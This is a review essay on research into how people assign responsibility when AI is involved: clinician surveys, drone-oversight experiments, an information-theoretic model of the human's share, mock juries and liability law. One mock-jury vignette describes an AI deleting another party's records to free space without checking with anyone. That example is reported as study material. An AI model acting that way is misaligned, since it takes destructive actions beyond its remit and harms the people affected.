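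*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians with the authority to prescribe drugs, mostly physicians, about cases much like the triage stories. In each of four cases, an AI agent issues a new prescription and the patient has a serious reaction. In two of them, the agent acts without reporting its confidence. In the other two, it reports its confidence and sends the case to a clinician, who agrees with the prescription and records why. Respondents rated from 0 to 5 how responsible the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient were.

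On average, participants held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in every case. But the average for individuals includes the patient, who got the lowest ratings throughout, despite having consented to the use of AI. The patient's low ratings pull the average down and hide how responsible participants held the clinician. In fact, the caption of the paper's bar chart lists the cases with a review as exceptions to the pattern.

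The contrast between organisations and individuals was weakest when the AI had low confidence and the clinician approved the prescription anyway. Reviewing clinicians got slightly less responsibility (0.16 points) when the AI had been highly confident, which again suggests that an AI's support partly excuses the clinician. LaRocco and colleagues argue that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI reveals its uncertainty and lets them make a real judgement. But approving a harmful prescription is itself a reason for blame, and a clinician approved the prescription in every case where the AI reported its confidence, so these cases can't separate the two explanations.

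Most respondents came from a single hospital system, and some opposed AI prescribing altogether. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) compared three medical settings in Germany, including an emergency triage case in which the clinicians and the AI disagree. Ratings of responsibility didn't differ significantly between the settings, but with only 68 clinicians each judging one case, the study could have detected only large differences.

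Clinicians also distinguish between who should bear responsibility and who will. LaRocco and colleagues' respondents gave organisations much of the responsibility, but in written comments they worried most that clinicians would be held liable by default. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for an AI's error. One, who worked in psychiatry, expected that "ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor", because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system.

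## Drone oversight: how people judge their own share

The triage experiments asked onlookers about a nurse, but people who oversee an AI system also judge their own part in what happens. These judgements may affect their work, since the physicians in Liu and Wu's trial diagnosed more accurately when the researchers told them that they bore full responsibility. They are also easier to check than onlookers' opinions about a fictional nurse, because researchers can record what overseers do and calculate how much they contributed.

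### One option or several

In *Don't blame me*, 274 people recruited online oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound announced a problem such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Some participants could select any of the six. For the others, an AI system greyed out all but four, two or one of them as unsafe. The researchers simulated this AI and made it perfectly accurate, so the correct action remained available in the first nine flights. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would have at least one crash to judge.

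Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and with the same statement about the system and its developer. Other statements covered causality (whether they had caused the crash and could have prevented it) and knowledge (whether they could have foreseen it and understood why it happened). People with only one option felt clearly less responsible than everyone else. They also saw themselves as less of a cause and felt less informed. Responsibility ratings didn't differ significantly between people with two, four and six options, but with about 70 people in each group, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

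Accuracy also improved only in the group with one option. Having two options instead of six improves the odds of a correct guess, but it probably didn't help here because the AI removed the least suitable actions first, and most people would have ruled those out anyway. Restricting the overseer therefore improved safety only when it also removed the feeling of responsibility. The researchers ask whether the law should require human oversight at all in such cases.

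People with one option could formally reject it, but doing so couldn't save the drone, and they rejected it in only about 3% of decisions. The researchers call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it shouldn't count as oversight. In the triage study, by contrast, onlookers held a nurse who merely approved an AI's decisions about as responsible as one who supervised the AI. But the approving nurse's veto, unlike the one in the drone study, could have changed the outcome by saving the patient.

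Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so having more options gave participants no more actual control over it. If they had only that crash in mind, the groups differed only in perceived control. But some were probably thinking of earlier crashes too. Participants with several options had sometimes chosen wrongly in the first nine flights, which those with one option could hardly do. Remembered mistakes may therefore explain part of the difference in felt responsibility. Asking about the last flight alone, or comparing people with equally good records, would help to separate the effect of these memories from that of perceived control.

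### Did the AI's rating change?

The paper is inconsistent about the AI. According to the abstract, judgements of the AI and its developer did not change between the groups. That is true of the developer, but in the results, ratings of the AI differed significantly between people with one option and people with six. The researchers write that these ratings "varied more" with one option, which sounds like a wider spread of answers, but their test compares how high the ratings are.

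The published test results give a rough idea of how large each effect was. Dividing the test statistic, H, by one less than the number of participants gives the proportion of variation in people's ranked answers explained by the number of options.

| What participants rated | H | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| Own causal role | 58.58 | 21% |
| Own knowledge | 18.56 | 7% |
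| AI's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

The AI's rating changed only slightly. People with one option felt much less responsible themselves, but they did not change their ratings of the AI or the developer by a similar amount.

The researchers also conclude that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, which most philosophical accounts say a computer system cannot be. The questionnaire's wording doesn't support this conclusion very well. Someone who agrees that "the system was responsible for the crash" may mean only that it caused the crash, as a broken rotor could. The questionnaire included single statements about control, blame and punishment, but the paper gives no results for them.

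### Calculating the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate how much of a decision depends on the human. They took it from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict something. If X is a decision and p(x) is the probability of each option, then

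H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A decision that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between six has about 2.58 bits.

Suppose an AI system produces a classification Y and a human then makes the final decision X. The human's share is

share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the human's decision that remains, on average, for someone who knows the AI's classification, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. The share is 0 if the classification completely determines the decision, and 1 if the decision has nothing to do with it. (Two of Douer and Meyer's later papers subtract H(X) instead of H(Y) in the second form, which is a slip.)

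In an invented example, an AI labels 100 drone landing sites, half "safe" and half "unsafe". The overseer sees the label and a camera picture, and decides to land at 50 and turn back at the other 50. Her decisions therefore have an entropy of 1 bit.

If the classifier is weak, she relies mainly on the picture and follows each label 70% of the time:

H(X|Y) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits, so her share is 88%.

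If the classifier is strong, she follows each label 95% of the time:

H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits, so her share is 29%.

The human can overrule any label from either classifier, so her control is the same, but her share is two-thirds smaller with the strong classifier. Douer and Meyer call this share causal responsibility. It measures how much she adds beyond what could be predicted from the AI's output, and it doesn't determine whether she deserves blame or has to answer for the result.

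This definition has some strange consequences. An overseer who ignores the AI and flips a coin gets a share of 100%. One who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends gets 0%, because the AI's output predicts her decisions perfectly. An overseer who never looks at the label but, like the AI, is always right also gets 0%, so the formula gives the same share to a human who depends on the AI and one who independently reaches the same conclusions.

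### What a rational overseer would contribute

To predict the human's share of responsibility before anyone does the task, Douer and Meyer assume that the human is perfectly rational and knows how accurate both she and the AI are. They also assume that she and the AI use different information, such as a camera picture and a heat signature. A rational overseer needs less evidence to declare a target when the AI raises an alarm than when it doesn't, and this difference grows with the AI's accuracy.

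The human's share depends mainly on how well she and the AI can each tell the two kinds of case apart, a measure called detection sensitivity. In Douer and Meyer's example of an autonomous weapon, her share falls below 20% once the AI's sensitivity is more than double hers. If their sensitivity is equal, her share is 40% to 60% when both are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor. Her share can rise again if the AI's designers disagree with her about how serious each kind of error is, because a rational human has less reason to follow a system with different priorities.

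In the model, it makes no difference whether the human must approve each attack or only has the option to stop it, because only the information she uses matters, and that is the same in both arrangements. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since she may contribute very little and still take the blame. Elish describes the same danger with her term "moral crumple zone".

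But a small share is a weaker excuse than it may seem, because it is an average over many decisions, and people usually assign blame for one. An overseer who agrees with an excellent AI 99 times out of 100 has a tiny share, but if she saw children on the landing site and let the drone land anyway, she had both the power and the knowledge to prevent the harm. Douer and Meyer contrast their model with a measure of responsibility for a single outcome, which equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would have made the agent's action decisive. If all three members of a panel vote the same way, one other vote has to change before a given member's vote is decisive, so N is 1 and each member's responsibility is one half. Douer and Meyer find this measure unsuitable for designing systems, which requires knowing the human's average contribution, but it is closer to what an angry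 relative or a court wants to know because it concerns a single case.

The model also gives a standard for comparison in the delivery drone task. If an overseer picks at random among the actions left to her, and each of the six comes up equally often overall, her share of responsibility is 0% with one option, 39% with two, 77% with four and 100% with six. Participants' felt responsibility was low with one option and higher, but about the same, with two, four or six, as if they considered only whether they had any choice. The comparison is rough because the participants didn't choose at random.

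### Theory, behaviour and feeling

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model in two experiments that distinguished three kinds of responsibility. Theoretical responsibility is the share a perfectly rational person would contribute. Measured responsibility is the share calculated by applying the formula to the decisions people actually made. Subjective responsibility is how much people thought they had contributed.

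In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw rectangles of varying height and decided whether each stood for an intact or a defective item. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights of the two kinds overlapped. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

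Douer and Meyer made the task hard for half of the participants and easier for the rest by changing how much the heights overlapped. Everyone completed 100 trials with each of two systems, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87%. Only the last 50 trials with each system counted towards their assessed performance.

The second experiment had 30 new participants, who all did the hard version of the task. Both systems distinguished defective items from intact ones well, but one was extremely cautious. It missed almost no defective items but also showed a red light for 65% of the intact ones.

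After using each system, participants rated three statements from 1 to 7, for example that the system had contributed little and they could have done as well without it. Higher scores in the last column mean that participants felt their own share was larger.

| Participant's ability and system | Theoretical share | Share in behaviour | Felt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
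| Weak, with strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong, with weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong, with strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak, with strong system (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak, with overcautious system (second experiment) | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

All three measures fell when the system was better and rose when the participants were better. The share in behaviour correlated at .98 with the theoretical share and at .94 with the felt share. These correlations are high, but they rest on only six group averages, which hide differences between individuals. They also don't measure differences in level. People's behaviour gave them an average share of 66%, while the theory gives 50%.

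Most of that gap comes from weak performers who had a strong system. They should have left nearly everything to the system, but their share was 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They and the system together performed worse than the system alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

Douer and Meyer attribute this to people overestimating their own ability. But the weak performers in the second experiment rated the system's ability at 5.9 and their own at 4.1, so they knew the system was better. Perhaps they didn't realise how much weight a better system deserves, or found it hard to just follow the light. The formula may also exaggerate the problem. If a tired participant sometimes clicks at random, her decisions become harder to predict from the light, and her calculated share goes up.

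People's sense of their own share of responsibility may have depended more on the system than on what they did. In a mediation analysis, the strongest link between the experimental conditions and the felt share ran through participants' ratings of how good the system was, and their actual behaviour mattered less. The six averages fit this pattern. By a simple calculation, the felt share correlates at .98 with the theoretical share, slightly more strongly than with behaviour, but with so few averages that difference could easily be chance.

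Participants also rated how far a human who uses the system "remains responsible for the classification process". This statement was separate from the three used to measure the felt share, which were not about blame and did not use the word "responsible". Weak performers with the strong system rated their own contribution at only 2.5, but rated the human's responsibility at 4.3, above the middle of the scale. In the second experiment, the figures were 2.3 and 4.0.

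Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of answers and concluded that people judge someone else's responsibility much as they judge their own. The difference in level, which the rescaling removes, may be the more interesting result. People seem to accept that a human can add little to a decision and still be responsible for it, perhaps because checking the items is the inspector's job. But the wording isn't the only possible reason for the gap, because one question was about the participants themselves and the other was about people in general.

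### Doing the task and watching it

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) repeated the factory task with 30 pairs of engineering students to compare people who do a task with people who watch it. One member of each pair made the decisions, while the other sat behind and could see the rectangle, the light, each decision and its result. Every decision-maker had the hard version of the task, and every pair worked with both a weak and a strong system. The two members answered the same questionnaire separately.

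| Measure of the human's share | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 69% | 12% |
| Shown in behaviour | 81% | 49% |
| Felt by the person doing the task | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Judged by the person watching | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Those watching distinguished less between the two systems when they rated the human's share, though they did not rate it higher overall. On a final question, people who had done the task said they relied much more on the strong system, while those watching thought these people had relied on it only slightly more.

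On the questionnaire, people doing the task gave ratings 2 points lower with the strong system, a drop of a third of the scale. Their share, as measured from their behaviour, fell by 32 percentage points, also about a third. The onlookers' ratings fell by only half as much. If the two scales are comparable, people who did the task had a better sense than the onlookers of how much the system had changed their work.

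Douer and Meyer suggest that onlookers underestimate the system's contribution, much as people often explain others' behaviour by character and overlook the situation. They warn that managers could blame users who were right to trust a system. They also mention a separate study of a factory control room, in which managers thought operators were more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified.

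In the experiment with pairs, though, it isn't clear that the onlookers were wrong about the strong system. They thought the human contributed more than the human felt, and judging by behaviour, the human did contribute a lot. If 1 on the scale stands for no contribution and 7 for a full one, the onlookers' rating of 3.1 corresponds to 35% and the humans' own rating of 2.5 to 25%, while the figure for behaviour was 49%. The onlookers' rating was too high only compared with what a rational person would have contributed, which was far less than the human did.

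People doing the task rated the weak system's ability at about 3.7 and their own at 4.3, although it was exactly as accurate as they were. They seem to have blamed its mistakes on poor quality and their own on bad luck. Onlookers rated the weak system 5.0 if they saw it first, but only 3.6 if they had already seen the strong one.

Nobody was harmed in these experiments, and participants learned after each decision whether it was right. A manager who hears about an accident afterwards knows less than the student in the second chair did, and might make larger errors.

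### Handing a selfish choice to a machine

People may involve a machine because they feel less responsible when it does more of the work. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman studied this by giving participants $10 to divide between themselves and a recipient. Participants could handle everything themselves or involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% involved ChatGPT even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the recipient significantly less than those who handled everything themselves.

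In a control version, a plain computer program replaced ChatGPT and the other steps stayed the same. Any machine puts some distance between giver and recipient, and the control was meant to separate that effect from the effect of an AI that seems able to bear responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that the AI's apparent responsibility made it easier for participants to be selfish. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it.

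The amounts alone are weak evidence, because participants chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, and people who wanted to keep more money may have been keener to do so. However, generous participants were more likely to involve the AI than selfish ones, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. The link between delegating and holding the AI responsible could also run the other way, if people used the AI first and then decided it was responsible.

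Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found no such advantage for machines. In their money-sharing game, people made a decision jointly with either another human or a machine, and felt equally responsible and equally guilty in both cases. The two studies are compatible because Kirchkamp and Strobel compared a machine with a human partner, while Tontrup and Sprigman compared an AI with a plain program. An AI may relieve people of more responsibility than a plain program does, but no more than another person does.

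People can be more willing to delegate a choice to a machine than to another person, even when the choice doesn't affect their own pay. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments with 5,639 people, who chose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A for seven children. Some could leave the choice to an AI and others to another participant, and those offered the AI delegated significantly more often. Anyone who delegated would never learn which donation was made.

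Participants also rated the AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as people adjusting their beliefs to justify passing on the responsibility. They had told participants almost nothing about how the AI worked, which made such adjustments easier. The behaviour resembles Alicke's blame validation, except that people change their view of the facts to avoid responsibility instead of assigning it.

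How people instruct a machine also affects how selfishly they act. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which people could gain by lying about the result of a die roll. When they reported the result themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, and around half when they chose the data to train it. When they set the machine a goal, more than 84% cheated.

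Giving an AI a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without telling one or asking for one. It may also protect them from other people's blame. In Carro and Lagnado's bank robbery stories, participants blamed the user much less when he had left the method to the AI than when he had ordered the robbery.

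## Mock juries: where blame goes when an AI cannot be held liable

In most experiments, participants can blame an AI system as much as they like because their judgements have no consequences. In court, a victim can't sue an AI system because it is not a legal person, and it has no money to pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and let them assign some of the fault to an AI system. They then told the jurors that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Many jurors moved at least some of the AI's share to the person who had used the AI, or to the victim.

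### Four parties, then three

Each participant judged two of four stories. In every story, a victim loses $100,000 and sues both the person who used a generative AI system (the user) and the company that developed and ran it (the deployer). In one, two neighbours keep their business data on the same server. One asks the AI to fix his slow website, and it deletes the other's sales records to free up space. The victim had set up the server himself and ignored two emails advising him to back up his files.

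Before judging, participants learned a simplified legal test of fault that required a party to have been negligent and the harm to have been unlikely without that negligence. They then divided 100 percentage points among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault at least once. Participants faulted the AI much more often in the two stories where it had contributed to the harm (37% and 40% of judgements) than in the two with no evidence that it had (10% and 16%).

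Some of these jurors saw the AI as acting on its own. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the records "without checking with anyone first", and thought the company deserved no separate blame because it had no direct part in the deletion. Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to. When jurors can't assign blame to the AI, only someone with the second view has an obvious party, the deployer, to take its share.

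Blaming the AI was only weakly related to seeing a mind in it. At the end, participants rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. The fault they had assigned to the AI correlated at only .12 with their ratings of planning and self-control and .11 with their ratings of feeling. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals rule out correlations above about .26. Joo found a clearer link, but he asked about the AI in the story rather than AI in daily life. A participant might think that ChatGPT has no mind and still think the AI in the story was scheming. Also, 66% of participants answered zero to both questions about feeling, so those ratings had little variation that could correlate with fault.

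Participants' answers about the factors in the path model of blame (causes, intentions, duties and abilities) predicted which party got more fault. In the second round, a party that ranked higher on these factors got at least as much fault as a lower-ranked one in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the shares were shuffled at random. The factors were much worse at predicting amounts. Two parties rated identically on them got shares within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% for shuffled shares. Courts need the amounts because compensation depends on them.

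For each question about ability, the survey supplied a fact, such as that the victim could have followed the advice to make backups, and scored the answer as right or wrong. The answers therefore don't measure perceived control.

### One division of fault, three verdicts

In another story, an author emails his unpublished novel to a few friends as an ordinary file, although his publisher had suggested links that don't allow downloads. One friend, an editor, uploads the file to an AI system and asks it to write his feedback for him. The company trains its system on users' uploads unless they opt out, and strangers later extract long passages from the system and post them online. The publisher cancels a $100,000 book deal.

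Nguyen and colleagues describe three jurors who at first assigned 10% of the fault to the author (the victim), 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor (the user) and 15% to the AI. After learning that the AI could not bear fault, each did something different with the AI's 15%.

- The first juror gave all of it to the deployer, whose share rose from 40% to 55%.
- The second kept the other three parties in the same proportions. Without the AI, their shares add up to 85, so each has to be divided by 0.85. The author's 10% becomes 11.8%, the deployer's 40% becomes 47.1% and the editor's 35% becomes 41.2%, and the juror entered the nearest whole numbers.
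- The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%. The deployer ended up with less fault than when the AI was there to share it.

The table shows what the author could recover under two common rules. Comparative negligence reduces the compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share, even if the other has no money.

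| What happened to the AI's 15% | Author / deployer / editor | Most the author can recover | If the editor cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer took it all | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| All three shared it in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| It moved to the author and the editor | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The author gets $15,000 less under the third verdict than under the first, even if everyone can pay. He would get the same $75,000 if the law left 15% of the blame with the AI and the AI had no money to pay its share.

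Other rules can make the differences larger or remove them. Under joint and several liability, the author can collect the whole sum from any defendant who is partly at fault. He would get $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 from the deployer even if the editor could not pay. Some states apply this rule only to a defendant with most of the fault. With a threshold of 51%, the deployer would owe the full $90,000 in the first verdict but only its own share of $47,000 in the second, although its share of the fault differs by 8 points. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault cannot recover damages, so the author would get nothing in all three verdicts.

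The three jurors show why a blame rating can't replace a judgement about accountability. They gave identical answers while they could still blame the AI, but then disagreed by $25,000 about what the deployer should pay. A juror who gives the AI 15% of the blame thinks it did something wrong, but the rating doesn't show who the juror thinks should make up for it. A juror in one of the other stories, who gave the AI's share to its maker, made this distinction: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

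### How often the victim or the user took over the fault

Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 judgements that passed the comprehension check. In 71 of these (73%), the deployer did not take over all of the AI's share. Fault moved to the user alone in 31 judgements, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Nguyen and colleagues call this shift "blame leakage".

The figure of 73% assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share of fault. It therefore counts the second juror's verdict as leakage, although that juror only removed the AI and kept the balance between the others the same. After allowing for such rescaling, fault still moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgements (27%). It moved to the user alone in 13, to the victim alone in 10 and to both in 3. Two other judgements are excluded because the AI had received all the fault, so there were no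 other shares to rescale. The lower figure is better evidence that people look for someone other than the company to blame.

Even the 27% may slightly overstate the legal rule's effect. People sometimes change their minds on a second reading, and because every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault, there was no comparison group that answered the same question twice without being told this. Forgetting and rounding are unlikely to explain much of the 27%, since participants saw their earlier answers and the researchers ignored changes of a point or less.

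By a rough calculation from the published percentages, about a quarter of the 97 judgements came from the two stories in which nothing linked the AI to the harm. In one, a man with a kidney condition is hospitalised after fasting on a friend's advice. The AI's diet plan was safe and included a warning that people with kidney problems should see a doctor. A juror who first blamed the AI and then moved the AI's share of the blame to the friend may have corrected a mistake.

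Because the scale divided blame among the parties, the third juror need not have thought any worse of the author. But a court that deducts the victim's share from the damages also divides blame this way, so the author loses money even if the juror's opinion of him hasn't changed.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that joint and several liability should apply to everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. In the third verdict, this rule would raise the author's compensation from $30,000 to $75,000 if the editor couldn't pay. It would not return the $15,000 the author lost when his own share of the fault rose, and it would change nothing in the 23 judgements where fault moved only to the victim.

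### Jurors at a liability threshold

The proposal could backfire if jurors invented fault for a rich company so the victim got paid. The last part of the experiment tested for this. Participants divided the fault among the three remaining parties again, now with a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars. Two-thirds had learned a rule with a threshold, and the rest had learned only comparative negligence and proportionate liability, which have none. The table shows how much each threshold rule raised the share of verdicts on the side of the threshold that favours the victim.

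| Rule | Verdict that favours the victim | Increase in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Deployer at 1% or more | 0.6 (−6.4 to 7.5) |
| Joint and several liability above a threshold | Deployer at 51% or more | 6.8 (−1.3 to 14.9) |
| Contributory negligence | Victim at 0% | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| No compensation for a victim with half the fault | Victim at 49% or less | 4.7 (−3.0 to 12.5) |

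None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, but together the rules raised the share of favourable verdicts by 3.9 percentage points, which is just significant. Only 10 of 258 verdicts under these rules crossed a threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. Among participants who had not heard of the thresholds, 3 of 131 verdicts crossed one.

The jurors who crossed a liability threshold rarely gave money as a reason. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which entitled the victim to $51,000 instead of nothing. The juror called it "a small adjustment" and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. Another raised the deployer's share in the novel case from 10% to exactly 51%, which made it liable for $95,000 instead of $10,000. To explain the change, this juror assumed that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe,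 which is not in the story. Both changes suggest that the calculator played a part, but a few cases can't show how common such reasoning is.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to abuse the rule they propose. The result for plain joint and several liability is encouraging, since 88% of the relevant verdicts had put the deployer's share of fault at 0% beforehand and hardly anyone raised that share. But participants weren't told which defendants could afford to pay, and joint and several liability helps a victim mainly when one of them can't. They therefore had little reason to distort their verdicts. Real jurors may well guess that a technology company is richer than a freelance editor. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an observational study by Best and Donohue, which found that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault when doing so would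 cancel the compensation.

The participants also differed from a real jury in other ways. All had at least a bachelor's degree, none discussed the case with anyone else, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey chose not to finish it.

### Wanting to punish something that cannot be punished

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* examined attitudes to two consequences of being accountable, compensation and punishment. In its main study, 3,315 Americans judged an offence in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, their desire to punish averaged 2.41 for the human and 1.42 for the machines.

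Yet they didn't expect punishing a machine to achieve much. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants who judged a machine tended to disagree that punishment would deter it (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89), though they thought it could learn from what it had done wrong (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay a victim. People who expected more deterrence or retribution wanted more punishment, but the correlations were modest (.34 and .28).

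Participants in this study therefore wanted to punish the machine even though they thought the punishment would mostly fail. Perhaps they used the punishment scale to express disapproval. If so, even a question about punishment can measure blame more than a considered view of who should bear the consequences.

Danaher worries that people may look for someone to punish when nobody suitable exists, a problem known as the retribution gap. Kneer and Christen offer their three-country study of the bombing of surrendering soldiers as evidence for it. The table gives the differences in moral responsibility in standard deviations.

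| Country | AI pilot rated below human pilot by | General rated higher for sending the AI by |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The pattern was the same in every country. The AI pilot's rating seems to have dropped most in Germany, but the variation between countries was not quite significant. Participants in the United States and Germany rated the AI's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, while in Japan the rating was too close to the midpoint to tell. Japanese participants held the general clearly responsible whichever pilot he had sent, whereas Americans and Germans did so only when he had sent the AI.

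Participants rated only how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, so these ratings don't show that people want to punish the machine or the general. In a footnote to an earlier draft, Kneer and Christen pointed out that retributivism is a theory of punishment and doesn't automatically carry over to blame. They added that the evidence that people are natural retributivists is mixed.

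Judgements of responsibility and punishment may diverge. Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 study by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than by delegating it to a person. The general's moral responsibility, by contrast, went up when he delegated to a machine. The settings differ too much to attribute the contradiction to the questions alone, but an experiment that measured both judgements using the same story could settle it.

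Philosophers also disagree about what a retribution gap would justify. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that the desire for retribution can't justify punishing anyone when a robot does harm and there is no clear candidate for blame. He thinks people should take responsibility for that desire, much as they might for an implicit bias.

### Who takes over the AI's share in law

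The law already has ways to deal with a party that is at fault but doesn't pay. An employer takes over an employee's entire share. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, the deployer in the novel case would owe 55% whatever the jurors preferred. But when a defendant is bankrupt, courts usually divide that defendant's share among the others in proportion to their fault, as the second juror did.

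The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, sets a rule specifically for AI. It covers discrimination suits in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision about a person. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), these include decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and public benefits. Courts must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. They assign none to the AI itself, and having used an AI is not a defence.

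In Colorado, a "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, whereas in the mock jury study it was the company that had built the AI. The city office that refused the housing benefit would be a deployer and its software supplier a developer. If the system misread pay slips more often for applicants of one ethnic group, and one of those applicants sued for discrimination, a court could divide the fault between the office and the supplier. The supplier would be liable only if the office had used the software in a way the supplier intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract that made the office or the supplier pay for discrimination caused by the other's own conduct would generally be void.

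The act doesn't let courts shift liability to the person who sues unless existing law already allows it, and it creates no new joint and several liability. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its new product liability directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must bring their national laws into line by the same date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). A victim has to show that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be made to pay for all of it.

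The directive would probably not help the author who lost his book deal. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), it makes companies that sell AI agents under their own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. In October 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back.

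### A driver, a carmaker and a real jury

A federal jury in Miami has divided fault between a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

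Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that Tesla argued the driver was entirely at fault. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla had to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

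Autopilot had no share of responsibility of its own, so we can't tell from the verdict whether any juror blamed the machine. The verdict does show that the damages a defendant owes can be far out of proportion to its share of fault. Tesla was assigned a third of the responsibility, but its punitive damages were almost five times the compensation it owed. Punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, not on how much of the crash was its fault.

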